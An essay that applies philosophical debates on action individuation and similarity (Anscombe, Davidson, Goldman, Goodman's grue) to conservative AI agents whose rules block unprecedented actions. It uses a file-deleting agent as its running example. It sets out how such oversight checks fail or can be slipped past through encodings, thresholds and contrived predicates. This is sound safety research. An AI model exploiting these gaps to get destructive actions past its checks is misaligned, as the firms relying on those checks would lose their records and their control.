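# Action individuation and why the novelty of an AI agent's action depends on how it is represented

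## What does it take for an AI agent to avoid unprecedented actions?

A conservative agent is an AI system that avoids actions or outcomes with no precedent in its experience, or asks someone before causing them. In AI safety research, this approach is meant to guard against mistakes that nobody foresaw. An action is probably harmless if many earlier actions like it were harmless, whereas an unprecedented action needs more scrutiny. But any two actions are alike in some respects and different in others, so an agent can compare a new action with old ones only under some description, and the choice of description can determine whether it finds a precedent. Philosophers have long worked on a closely related problem, action individuation, which concerns when two descriptions refer to the same action.

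An agent here is a system that pursues goals by producing a series of actions, as in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). An action is whatever the system can emit at one step, such as a motor command, a chess move or a line typed into a computer's command shell. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) follows the usual formalism and divides time into numbered steps. At step $t$ the agent emits an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$, a number that scores how well things are going. The history is the list of all these triples so far. A policy is a rule that takes a history and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action.

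### Why keep to precedent

Cohen and Hutter think that in a sufficiently complex environment, nobody can list everything an agent must not do, although they grant that a complete list would make the agent safe. For example, a list for an office assistant might forbid emailing the payroll to strangers but omit most of the ways the assistant could lose a year's invoices.

Another obvious way, letting the agent learn from its mistakes, is fine only if its actions have no lasting effects or someone resets the world between attempts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees essentially try every behaviour and see what works. They use "catastrophe" for any harm that nobody can repair, even one as limited as a crashed robotic vehicle, and they score an agent by multiplying its chances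 of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting through each step has about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand of them, and no later success makes up for a failure. An agent that learns only by trying things cannot be cautious either, because it cannot tell whether an untried action will turn out very well or disastrously.

Designers can avoid both problems by relying on precedent. If they have a record of actions that turned out well, they can have the agent stay close to it without ever having to describe the disaster. But the agent then also passes up, or has to ask about, every good idea that nobody has had before. Cohen and Hutter prove a related theorem for an idealised agent that takes too much computation to run except in very simple cases.

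### Conservative concepts and conservative plans

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked out a version of the idea in *Conservative concept boundary*, a page on Arbital, a wiki about AI alignment. A conservative concept is one that stays simple while admitting as few instances as possible. In his example, someone has a category in mind and reveals that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to it and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers and is simple, but it also admits −1 and 9^999, which resemble the examples in little besides being odd. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits as well and admits only nine numbers. "Primes between 3 and 19" admits seven, but the rule is slightly more complicated. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" admits four, but it is just a list, so nothing new could ever qualify. The two aims of simplicity and few instances conflict,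 and Yudkowsky does not specify how to weigh them.

The concept should cover few instances because an agent that optimises hard will not settle for a typical one. Yudkowsky recalls an early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of what it should bring about. The simplest concept that separates smiles from other things might also cover microscopic smiley faces made of molecules, and an agent could make far more of those than smiling people.

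His burrito problem is another example of the same problem. Designers show an AI five burritos and five other objects, then ask it for a burrito that is safe to eat. A learner that looks for the simplest boundary between the two groups has no reason to add "and not poisonous" unless one of the negative examples was a poisoned burrito. If the designers include one with botulinum toxin, the learner may still not rule out ricin, and if they add one with ricin, it may still not rule out radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, the designers could instead rely on the positive examples, none of which contains poison. The concept must still allow a sixth burrito that is not molecularly identical to any of the first five.

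Taylor and colleagues make the same point with a machine that learns what a screwdriver is from 10,000 scanned examples. The simplest concept that fits the scans may include extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to make. The narrowest concept covers only the 10,000 originals, and since the machine cannot copy any of them to the precision of the scan, nothing it made would count as a screwdriver. They want a concept between these two, but they say it is not yet clear whether "conservative concept" names a natural category or only an intuition.

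Yudkowsky points out that a wholesome burrito and a poisoned one can produce identical photographs. The boundary therefore has to be drawn around the burritos that cause the camera's data. A boundary around pictures of burritos, however tight, would not protect against the poisoned one.

Conservative planning applies the idea to the steps of a plan as well as its result. An AI planning conservatively would make a burrito by buying ingredients and cooking them, not by having nanomachines assemble one. If a game character has learned to move a box from players who walk, and is then given the power to fly, its conservative plan is still to walk. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* describes such plans as resembling either plans already on a whitelist or chains of cause and effect already found in the environment. Sometimes an unusual plan is better, for example because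 it has fewer side effects than any ordinary one. Yudkowsky suggests that the AI then flag the unusual step and show it to the user to check before the AI acts.

Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher commenting on Yudkowsky's text, questioned whether conservatism needs a mechanism of its own. He proposed that the AI keep a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and make the thing most likely to be a burrito, rather than the most burrito-like thing. Yudkowsky was not sure that this was equivalent to conservatism. If the negative examples happened to be stale and the positive ones fresh, the learner might still make something extremely fresh. Christiano replied that if some process can actually check whether something is a burrito, a learner that has the concept "definitely a burrito" earns high reward by acting on it, so ordinary training produces the caution. He thought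 such a judge might be feasible, since it could inspect about 1% of cases and use fifty times the producer's resources on them. This seems reasonable to me as an account of training, but it is less reassuring for irreversible actions, because a judge that inspects one action in a hundred would not stop a ruinous one among the rest.

Yudkowsky himself worries that if designers rely on conservatism to restrain a very capable optimiser, its search will tend to find any dangerous option that the definition happens to class as normal. The definition would then have to be free of loopholes, and he leaves open whether any simple definition could be.

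### The parts of a blocking rule

Suppose a firm uses an AI agent to manage files by running shell commands, and has a record of 200 actions that people have approved. Forty of them delete temporary folders with commands of the form `rm -r /tmp/...`, which permanently remove a folder and everything in it. Many others move files within `/srv/archive`, where the firm keeps its old documents, but none of the 200 deletes anything there. The agent now proposes `rm -r /srv/archive/2019`. Should a rule against unprecedented actions stop it?

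Any such rule has five parts, each of which someone has to choose. The precedent log is the record of past or approved actions, here the 200. The encoding, or representation, is the set of features used to describe an action for comparison. A raw encoding keeps the action as the agent emits it, in this case as the characters of the command. A semantic encoding is meant to capture what the action means or does, such as which files it would delete. The similarity metric computes the distance between two encoded actions. The threshold is the distance beyond which an action counts as unprecedented. The fifth part is what happens to a flagged action.

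Write $L$ for the log, $\varphi$ for the encoding, $d$ for the metric and $\theta$ for the threshold. The rule flags action $a$ when

$$\min_{p \in L} d(\varphi(a), \varphi(p)) > \theta.$$

This rule finds the approved action nearest to the proposed one and flags the proposal if the distance between them is too large. An anomaly detector is a program that computes a score of unusualness, such as this distance, and flags or blocks whatever exceeds a threshold.

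Exact matching is the special case $\theta = 0$. A metric assigns distance zero only to identical encodings, so the rule then flags every action whose encoding differs from all those in the log. If the encoding is the bare command string, an approved `rm -r /tmp/build-0411` is no precedent for `rm -r /tmp/build-0412`. Cohen and Hutter consider the analogous policy for a learning agent, which takes only actions it has already seen its mentor (a person or a policy known to be safe) take in the current state. They grant that this may be adequate for a weak agent in a simple environment. In a complex environment the same state rarely recurs, and if the environment changes over time, an action that was once safe in a state may no longer be safe there. A threshold larger than any possible distance flags nothing. With the encoding and metric held fixed, raising the threshold or adding to the log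 can remove flags but never create them.

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, built nearly this rule into a learning agent and tested it on car parking, pole-balancing, helicopter hovering and business management. The agent stores cases, each pairing a situation with the action taken in it. A new situation is "known" if its nearest stored case lies within the threshold and "unknown" otherwise. They measured distance as Euclidean (straight-line) distance and used only tasks where it had already worked, noting that it does not suit many others.

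*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a closely related rule. Its agent works out what a default algorithm would do, looks up the stored situations in which the mentor chose that same action, and asks for help if the nearest of them is further from the current situation than the threshold. This fits the formula if $\varphi$ records both the situation and the action, and if $d$ is the distance between the situations when the actions match and infinite when they do not. With an empty log every distance is infinite, so the agent starts by asking. The rule assumes a finite set of actions in which it is already clear whether two actions are the same. A thermostat has such a set, but the set for an agent that types commands is so large that most actions in it never recur.

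The scheme relies on an assumption that Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. It says that the loss from using the mentor's answer from a similar situation is at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two situations. Whether this holds depends on how situations are encoded. Two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, normally carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, an encoding that recorded size as a single number would put a dangerous spot right next to a harmless one, and a better encoding would have to place them farther apart. Plaut and colleagues note that the agent doesn't need to have the encoding explicitly, only some way to obtain the distance to the nearest earlier situation. Whoever supplies that distance still has to decide which situations count as near.

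*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014) sets the threshold for an agent that learns from demonstrations at three times the average distance between each recorded situation and its nearest neighbour. If the average is 0.2, the agent requests a demonstration for any situation further than 0.6 from the record. This rule works in any domain, but the average depends on the encoding and on what is in the log (forty near-identical deletions would lower it). Plaut and colleagues derive their threshold from a trade-off between harm and the number of questions the agent asks. Halving the threshold halves their bound on the harm, but it multiplies one term in their bound on the number of questions by $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions in the encoding. That factor is 8 for three dimensions and about a million for twenty, so with a richer description of its situation,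 an agent may need to ask far more questions to be equally cautious.

Once an agent flags an action as unprecedented, it needs a way to handle it. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), a post announcing the agenda by Taylor and colleagues, imagines a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and has to decide whether the cat counts as food. In one design, the robot recognizes that the question has no clear answer and pauses to consult a person. In another, it assumes that doubtful things are not food, which amounts to blocking the action. Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to its mentor, who picks the action instead. Blocking is not always safe, since an agent flying a helicopter cannot simply do nothing. García and Fernández have their agent fall back on a mediocre but robust baseline policy until it returns to known situations.

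Asking also changes the log. In Plaut and colleagues' scheme, the mentor's answer becomes a new precedent, which the agent can then repeat without asking again in any case within the threshold of that precedent. If the firm's rule works the same way, a clerk who approves `rm -r /srv/archive/2019` may also have approved deleting the 2020 archive, depending on the encoding.

It is still unclear whether the clerk will ever see the question. The log's 200 entries include the command forty times and the archive many times, but never both together. The entries don't establish which of these similarities should count as precedent.

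## When do two descriptions pick out the same action?

Someone watching the agent run `rm -r /srv/archive/2019` could say that it ran a command, deleted a folder, freed some disk space or destroyed the firm's records for 2019. The precedent log needs one entry if these are four descriptions of one action, but four if they are separate actions, and some of those four may match earlier entries while others do not. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about which way to count. Designers cannot use any of the main views to determine whether an action has a precedent without also choosing which kinds of action to compare.

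### One action, many descriptions

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) imagines a man pumping drinking water into the cistern of a house. Someone has poisoned the source, and the people in the house lead a state that is exterminating the Jews. The poisoner hopes that better people will take power once these leaders are dead, and he has told the man at the pump all this. As he pumps, the man is also contracting muscles, casting an odd shadow on a rockery and making the pump click in a rhythm (reprinted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*).

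Anscombe asks whether a man who moves his arm, operates the pump, replenishes the water supply and poisons the inhabitants is performing four actions or one. She answers that he is performing one. Given the circumstances, moving his arm is operating the pump, replenishing the supply and poisoning the household. The circumstances matter because the same movement at a pump with clean water would poison nobody. Even an exact record of the man's arm movements would therefore not show which of these things he did.

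She wanted to explain intention. A man may know that he is sawing a plank without knowing that it is Smith's plank. "Sawing a plank" and "sawing Smith's plank" describe the same action, but it is intentional only under the description he knows. Asking "Why?" puts many of an action's descriptions in order. The man at the pump moves his arm to operate the pump, operates it to replenish the supply, and may replenish the supply to poison the inhabitants. This excludes "beating out a rhythm", since he probably doesn't know he is doing that, but it still leaves four descriptions to choose from.

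Donald Davidson gave a more domestic example in 1963. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room, and without knowing it he also alerts a prowler that he is home. Davidson counts one action with four descriptions. Pfeifer (1989), in *Actions and Other Events*, quotes the test that Davidson later proposed for events in general, on which $x$ and $y$ are the same event exactly when they have the same causes and the same effects:

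$$x = y \iff \forall z\,[(z \text{ caused } x \leftrightarrow z \text{ caused } y) \land (x \text{ caused } z \leftrightarrow y \text{ caused } z)].$$

The test is less useful than it looks because causes and effects are usually events too, and we can apply it only if we can already tell those events apart.

The main argument for this coarse-grained view is its simplicity. The University of Notre Dame's *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004), a seminar handout, compares describing one action in two ways to calling one machine both "the laptop" and "the computer on my desk". The view also easily explains why flipping the switch and turning on the light are so closely connected, since on this view they are the same action. Anyone who counts two actions needs another explanation. Causation can't provide it, because flipping the switch causes the light to go on but does not cause the man's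 act of turning it on.

### A different act for each property

The best-known opponent is Goldman, whose 1994 article *Action and Crime* develops arguments he first published in 1970. He holds that an act is an agent's exemplifying a property at a time, and that acts are identical only if they share the same agent, property and time. Flipping a switch and turning on a light are different properties, since a person can flip a switch that is connected to nothing. On this view, the man with the prowler performs at least four acts.

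Goldman relies mostly on the logical principle that if $x$ and $y$ are one thing, whatever is true of $x$ is true of $y$. Suppose Ned plays the piano, which puts Dolly to sleep in one room and wakes Molly in another. On the coarse-grained view, playing the piano, putting Dolly to sleep and waking Molly are the same act. Ned's playing woke Molly, so his putting Dolly to sleep must also have woken Molly, which seems false. Pfeifer sets out a similar argument that uses Davidson's test against him. Pulling the trigger caused the gun to fire, but killing the victim apparently did not, so the pulling and the killing have different effects and cannot be one event.

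The word "by" poses a further problem for the claim that two descriptions pick out the same act. A chess player checkmates his opponent by moving his queen, but he does not move his queen by checkmating his opponent. Identity holds in both directions, so a relation that holds in only one direction suggests two acts. Adverbs can also distinguish acts. If a secret agent identifies herself by saying that she has come to pick up the garbage, she signals secretly but speaks openly.

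Michael Moore, the legal philosopher whose book Goldman was answering, replies that the killing did cause the gun to fire and that saying so merely sounds odd. He compares it with the remark that the most discussed event of the decade caused much discussion, which is true but redundant. Goldman points out that this redundancy cannot explain the piano case, because "putting Dolly to sleep" contains no information about Molly. Norvin Richards objects to the argument from "by" that Gerald Ford was the most powerful American by virtue of being President, and not the other way round, yet the President and the most powerful American were the same man. Goldman agrees, but he thinks Ford's being President and his being the most powerful American were two states of affairs, and he compares acts to states of affairs.

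An obvious objection to Goldman is that he counts too many acts. Moore objects that if John kisses Mary tenderly on the cheek, she gets one kiss, however many properties it has. Goldman agrees that there is only one kissing. He counts kissing tenderly and kissing on the cheek as further acts, but they belong to different kinds, so neither is a second instance of kissing. He arranges such acts in a tree, with a bodily movement at the root and each higher act done by doing the ones below it. The handout describes the ways he thinks one act can generate another. Flipping a switch generates turning on a light because it causes the light to come on, and moving a chess piece generates checkmate because of the rules. Jumping 18 feet generates outjumping Jim if Jim jumped only 15, and going for a run generates going for a run at a certain speed, which just describes the run more fully.

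This answers the objection about the kiss, but Goldman admits that the objection can return when the other person is described in different ways. If Mary is both John's wife and Trudy's mother, then John's kissing his wife and his kissing Trudy's mother might count as two kissings. One remedy, which Goldman takes from Jaegwon Kim, is to treat acts as the same if they involve the same objects, however those objects are described.

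### When does a killing happen?

Judith Jarvis Thomson, Irving Thalberg and Carl Ginet take an intermediate position, on which larger actions have smaller ones as parts. Ulatowski (2008), in *How Many Theories of Act Individuation Are There?*, describes such an action as a sequence of causally related events that includes a bodily movement and some of its effects. In Ginet's version, the larger action consists of a core action and outer layers of consequence or circumstance. Pulling the trigger is then part of killing someone, roughly as an engine is part of a car.

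The best argument for this view concerns time. Suppose Smith shoots Jones on Monday and Jones dies in hospital on Wednesday. If the killing is just the movement of Smith's finger, it was over on Monday, and Jones died two days after Smith killed him. Thomson pointed out how odd this sounds. If the killing has the shot and the death as parts, it starts on Monday and ends on Wednesday.

But in an example Moore borrows from Davidson, a queen poisons a man and dies before he does. On the intermediate view, she is still killing him after her own death. Moore prefers to date the killing to her movement. He says the movement happens once, at the start, but becomes a killing only when the victim dies, because only then has it caused a death. Goldman suspects that there is no determinate answer to when the killing happens, and thinks his own view allows either date. Moore reports that courts use different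 dates for different purposes. They use the time of the bodily movement to decide whether a killer intended to kill when he acted, but they count the statute of limitations from the death.

An agent that deletes files raises the same difficulty, along with the question of where a chain of computer operations begins and ends. Suppose the agent deletes `/srv/archive/2019`, and nobody discovers that it held a firm's only copy of a contract until a court asks for the contract two years later. On the intermediate view, the action of losing the firm its case has barely begun when the agent runs the command. On Moore's view, running the command is not yet an action of losing the firm its case. A blocking rule has to work before the agent runs anything, so on either view it can use that description only by predicting the command's effects.

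### How people count actions

Ginet thought that each of these theories had some support in ordinary talk and that the dispute was merely verbal. Ulatowski replied that nobody had checked what ordinary people think, even though Goldman had said he wanted to explain their concept of action. Ulatowski randomly assigned 75 undergraduates in introductory philosophy classes at Weber State University one of two stories based on Anscombe's pump.

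In the poison story, Smith's job is to pump water to a house whose occupants are healthy. Jones tells him that someone is contaminating the source with a deadly poison. Smith says he doesn't care and just wants to earn his pay, and the occupants die. In the other story, the occupants have severe infections and the water contains an antibiotic. Smith is just as indifferent, but the occupants live. Ulatowski then asked whether Smith's operating the pump was "the same thing" as his poisoning (or saving) the occupants, or distinct from it.

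Of the students who read the poison story, 61% said that they were the same thing, while 87% of those who read about the antibiotic said that they were distinct. Chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference ($\chi^2(1, N = 75) = 17.613$, $p < .001$). Ulatowski concludes that how people count actions seems to depend on whether the consequences are good or bad, so no simple theory that treats all cases alike will match it.

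This evidence comes from one pair of stories and a small group of students at one university. The wording may also have affected their answers, since someone who says that pumping the water was "the same thing" as poisoning the family may only mean that Smith's job does not excuse him. If the pattern is general, though, people might describe harmless deletions narrowly, as clean-up commands, and mention the consequences only when something has gone wrong. A precedent log would then contain few descriptions of consequences to compare with a new proposal.

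Maher (2011), in *Action Individuation*, objects that the available theories tend to emphasise descriptive features of an action, such as its time, place, causes and effects. He develops a suggestion from Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom, distinguishing actions by what licenses them and what they license. Two clerks might type the same deletion command, one because the firm's retention policy requires it and the other without any authority. On Maher's approach these would presumably be different actions, and only the authorised one might entitle the firm to tell a customer that it has properly disposed of his records.

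For actions on files, permission may well matter more than the exact text of the command. But the firm would have to decide what authorizes which actions before it could encode them by permission.

### Precedents concern kinds of action

A particular action is an event that happens once and cannot happen again, such as the agent's deletion of `/tmp/build-0411` at 14:05 on a certain Tuesday. A kind of action, such as deleting a temporary folder, can include many particular actions. If a precedent had to be the same particular action, nothing would ever have a precedent. The 200 entries in the firm's log can therefore serve as precedents only because they belong to kinds.

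The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby similarly distinguishes Mary's action from the things Mary did. She says that different descriptions of the action correspond to different things Mary did, namely flip the switch and turn on the light. Other people can do both things, but nobody else can perform Mary's particular action.

It seems to follow that the dispute between Davidson and Goldman makes no difference to novelty. To test this, let $K(a)$ be the set of kinds that apply to whatever the agent does by running command $a$. With $L$ for the log as before, the new kinds are

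$$N(a) = K(a) \setminus \bigcup_{p \in L} K(p),$$

that is, the kinds that apply to $a$ and to nothing in the log. Suppose the firm considers only three kinds: running `rm -r`, deleting a folder and deleting something from the archive. For Davidson, the deletion of `/srv/archive/2019` is one action that falls under all three. For Goldman, it involves three acts, one of each kind. Either way, only deleting something from the archive is new to the log, so $N(a)$ has the same single member on both views.

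The equivalence can fail if the firm doesn't specify carefully what its rule applies to. Suppose it tells the agent to block any action that belongs to no kind found in the log. On Davidson's way of counting, the rule allows the archive deletion because that deletion is a folder deletion, and the log has plenty of those. On Goldman's, the act of deleting something from the archive belongs only to that kind, which is not in the log, so the rule blocks it. The agent cannot run the command without performing that act, so it must not run the command.

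The firm can fix this by making its rule cover everything the agent does by running one command. Goldman translates his opponents' single act as the movement at the root of his tree, or perhaps as the entire tree. He needs a unit like this for criminal law. A man who drives drunk, too fast and on the wrong side of the road commits three offences, which suits Goldman's way of counting. But a court should not punish someone for both battery and aggravated battery over one punch, so it also needs a way to group acts together. The firm could block a command if any kind in $N(a)$ is one it cares about, and both philosophers would then get the same result.

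They would also need the same list of kinds. Suppose the auditors have asked the firm to keep `/srv/archive/2019`. On Davidson's view, "deleting `/srv/archive/2019`" and "deleting the folder the auditors asked for" are both true descriptions of the act, and the second may well describe something new. If Goldman adopts Kim's remedy, the two phrases pick out one act because they involve the same folder. A log that recorded only which object the agent deleted would then omit the auditors' request. Goldman could add the request as a further property of the act, but only if someone had already noticed that it mattered.

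The intermediate view would let the firm look up the parts of an action as well as the whole, so a familiar first step might belong to an unfamiliar longer action. But someone would still have to choose the list of kinds under which to look them up. If that list includes enough kinds, every action is old under some descriptions and new under others, as Nelson Goodman's work on similarity would suggest.

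### Which description is relevant?

Anscombe raised a similar problem for ethics in her 1958 essay *Modern Moral Philosophy*. Immanuel Kant's best-known moral test, as examined in *A solution to the problem of relevant descriptions* (2014), is to act only on a maxim that one could at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, so it includes a description of the action. Suppose someone lies to the police to protect a refugee. "Tell lies when convenient" and "mislead people who intend to do serious harm" might both describe her action, but only the first looks like a bad universal law.

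O'Neill (2004), in *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, quotes Anscombe's complaint that Kant never thought a lie could have any relevant description except as a lie. Anscombe thought Kant's test was useless without some stipulation about which descriptions are relevant. She made the same charge against John Stuart Mill, who she thought had overlooked that murder and theft also have other descriptions. O'Neill doubts that the problem is specific to Kant and Mill, since almost any ethical theory, including the Aristotelian kind Anscombe preferred, judges actions under descriptions.

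Barbara Herman, a leading Kantian, replies that people come to Kant's test with some guidance on how to describe their actions. They have already learned, usually in childhood, what she calls rules of moral salience. These rules make a person notice features of a situation that may be morally dangerous, which she can then include in the maxim she tests, but they do not create duties. A person with a decent upbringing would notice that she was about to deceive someone before she asked whether the deception was justified.

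This is plausible as an account of how people come to notice things, but O'Neill asks what shows that the rules pick out the right features. She also worries that if the rules settle too much, little will be left for Kant's test to settle. Kant himself distinguished between determining judgement, in which a person has a category and asks whether something falls under it, and reflecting judgement, in which she has only the particular case and must find a category for it. Someone checking whether a bird is a chaffinch makes a determining judgement, while someone wondering what sort of bird it is must make a reflecting one.

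A blocking rule with a fixed encoding makes only determining judgements, which place an action under categories chosen in advance. If its designers included the feature "deletes a folder" but left out "destroys the only copy", the command `rm -r /srv/archive/2019` will match forty precedents, even if that folder holds the only copy of its files.

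## Why is every action new under one description and familiar under another?

Any description of actions divides all possible actions into classes, where the members of a class count as the same. This division is called a partition, and each action belongs to exactly one of its classes. Grouping actions by exact string gives one partition, and grouping them by command name gives another. Under a given partition, an action is unprecedented if its class contains no action from the precedent log.

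### Splitting and merging classes

The finest partition puts each particular action in its own class, so every action is new. The coarsest partition puts all actions in one class, so only the agent's first action is new.

Partition $Q$ refines partition $P$ if every class of $Q$ lies inside a class of $P$. For example, the firm might split "deletes a folder" into "deletes a temporary folder" and "deletes any other folder". Write $[a]_P$ for the class of $P$ that contains action $a$, and $L$ for the log as before. If $a$ is new under $P$, its class contains no logged action. Its class under $Q$ is part of that class, so

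$$[a]_Q \cap L \subseteq [a]_P \cap L = \varnothing,$$

and $a$ is new under $Q$ too. Splitting classes can therefore add novelties but never remove any, and merging classes can remove them but never add any.

Designers can also choose a partition that makes any set $S$ of unlogged actions new and every other action familiar, as long as the log has at least one entry. They put $S$ in one class and all other actions in a second class. The whole log then lies in the second class, so only the actions in $S$ count as new. If the agent proposes ten different commands that are not in the log, there are 1,024 possible patterns of verdicts on them, and some partition produces each one. Most of these partitions would be absurd, but the designers can't tell which ones from the log alone.

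A rule with a threshold above zero does not divide actions into classes, because an action can be close to two others that are far from each other. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, adapts an example from William James: Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. If each approved action enters the log, an agent might move from a harmless command to a disastrous one by steps that each fall within the threshold. Threshold rules give designers at least as much freedom as partitions do, because a designer can reproduce any partition by encoding each action as the label of its class and setting the threshold to zero.

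### Five verdicts on one command

Suppose the forty approved deletions of temporary folders are the only deletions among the log's 200 entries. The agent proposes `rm -r /srv/archive/2019`, and the folder holds the only copy of some of the firm's records. The firm could describe the command in at least five ways.

| Description | Precedents | Verdict | What else it would let through | What else it would block |
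|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string | None | New: block | A repeat of `rm -r /tmp/build-0411` after someone has put the only backup there | `rm -r /tmp/build-0412`, if only build 0411 is in the log |
| Command name (`rm`) | Forty | Familiar: allow | `rm -r /srv`, which deletes the whole archive | `df`, which only reports free disk space, if nobody has approved it before |
| Command name and top directory (`rm`, `/srv`) | None | New: block | Deleting anything under `/tmp`, however valuable | Deleting an empty folder under `/srv` |
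| Effect: frees disk space | Forty | Familiar: allow | Everything | Nothing |
| Effect: destroys the only copy of a record | None, if no approved action did so | New: block | Emailing the payroll to a stranger | Erasing a customer's record at his request |

A check that classifies actions only by whether they free disk space will block nothing. The log already contains forty deletions, which freed space, and moves within the archive, which did not, so any action the agent proposes will have a precedent.

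"Destroys the only copy of a record" seems to identify the danger best, but whether an action is new under that description depends heavily on the log. If one of the forty temporary folders had held the only copy of an invoice, destroying an only copy would have a precedent, and no later action would be blocked as new under this description. The agent also has to look for other copies, because it cannot tell from the text of a command whether they exist.

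Adding the top directory to the command name sorts actions into finer categories, so it can only make more actions count as new, and here it adds the one the firm wanted. But the firm can't rank all five descriptions from lax to strict. For example, an `mv` command within the archive can overwrite an existing file and destroy its only copy. The effect is then new, even though the command name and directory are both familiar.

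If the firm uses every feature it can think of at once, almost every possible combination will be new. With $k$ yes-or-no features and all combinations possible, there are $2^k$ classes, and 200 entries can occupy at most 200 of them. With eight features, at least 56 of the 256 classes are empty, and each further feature doubles the number of classes.

### Counting shared properties

We could also compare actions under many descriptions and count how often they match. The physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in the 1960s that if the count includes every possible description, it is the same for any two distinct objects. He called this the theorem of the ugly duckling, after Andersen's story, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

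Four objects are enough to show how the proof works: deleting a temporary folder, moving a temporary file, deleting an archive folder and moving an archive file. A predicate here is the set of objects it is true of. Each object is either in the set or not, so there are $2^4 = 16$ predicates, including one true of everything and one true of nothing.

Any of these predicates that is true of both deletions can also be true of the temporary move, the archive move, both or neither, so the deletions share $2 \times 2 = 4$ predicates. Every other pair also shares exactly four, including deleting an archive folder and moving a temporary file. For $n$ objects, any two share $2^{n-2}$ predicates, as Imafuku (2025) sets out in *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work*. If the log has 200 distinct entries and the agent proposes an action that isn't among them, the proposal shares $2^{199}$ predicates with each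 entry.

The firm could dismiss most of these predicates as junk and count only a few basic features, but it would then have to decide which features are basic. Suppose it chooses "deletes" and "in the archive". Someone else could keep "deletes" but replace "in the archive" with "matched", which is true of an action that both deletes and is in the archive, or neither deletes nor is in the archive.

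| Action | Deletes | In the archive | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a temporary folder | Yes | No | No |
| Move a temporary file | No | No | Yes |
| Delete an archive folder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Move an archive file | No | Yes | No |

With the firm's two features, deleting an archive folder differs from moving an archive file in one respect and from moving a temporary file in two. With "deletes" and "matched", it differs from the first in two respects and from the second in one. "Matched" sounds contrived, but the two pairs of features contain the same information. Someone who had grown up using "deletes" and "matched" would have to define "in the archive" as true of an action when both of those features apply or neither does, and that definition would sound just as contrived to them.

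The theorem is a fact about sets, and it has absurd implications about ducklings only if we also assume that every predicate corresponds to a genuine property and that things are similar to the degree that they share properties, with each property counting equally. Almost nobody would accept both assumptions. Imafuku, for example, gives more weight to predicates that a shorter computer program can generate. A firm can therefore still use precedents, but only if it gives some descriptions more weight than others.

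### Goodman on similarity

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman attacked the notion of similarity in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970). *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) quotes him calling it "invidious, insidious, a pretender, an imposter, a quack". He argued that two things are similar only in some respect, just as something moves only relative to something else. If Mary says that John is like Bill, nobody knows what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players, and once she has said that, the word "like" adds nothing.

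In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a bystander may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers about who owns them and where they are going. Which two bags are most alike therefore depends on which respects matter to the person comparing them. Another of Goodman's points applies directly to precedents. He denied that similarity can determine whether two pieces of behaviour repeat the same behaviour, because one first has to decide what counts as a repetition.

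This is right about a log that records only that one action is "similar" to another. But Medin and colleagues object that Goodman treats similarity as a match in a single respect, whereas people usually combine several. The result depends on how they combine them, so naming the respects is not enough to determine how similar two things are. Two designers who agree on the features of a command may still disagree about whether a matching name makes up for a different directory.

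### Grue for a precedent log

Goodman's best-known argument, from *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), concerns prediction. Suppose every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman calls something grue if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not. Until that date, every examined emerald is both green and grue. The evidence seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but they make conflicting predictions about the emeralds nobody has examined yet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), learning by induction therefore requires distinguishing projectible predicates, which can be extended to new cases, from non-projectible ones.

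The same construction works on a precedent log. Suppose the firm's log ends on 30 September, and its forty approved deletions all removed temporary folders. Call a deletion temparchival if it happens by that date and removes a temporary folder, or happens later and removes an archive folder. All forty deletions are temparchival. If the agent runs `rm -r /srv/archive/2019` on 1 October, that deletion is also temparchival and so has forty precedents, while deleting a new temporary folder that day is not and has none. A rule that used this predicate to identify precedents would block the routine clean-up and allow the archive deletion.

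Goodman argues that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "temparchival" is not a good reason to exclude it. Let "archotemporary" cover archive deletions until 30 September and temporary ones afterwards. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define "deletes a temporary folder" as temparchival until 30 September and archotemporary after it, so for them the ordinary description would be the one whose definition mentions a date.

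Norton, in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, replies that the argument depends on a perfect symmetry between the odd predicates and the ordinary ones, and that because of this dependence it does not pose a new problem. He grants that the symmetry can hold in contrived circumstances. It probably does not hold for a working computer. Many systems empty `/tmp` when they restart and leave the archive alone, so a defender of "temparchival" would also have to redescribe restarting, and then everything connected with it.

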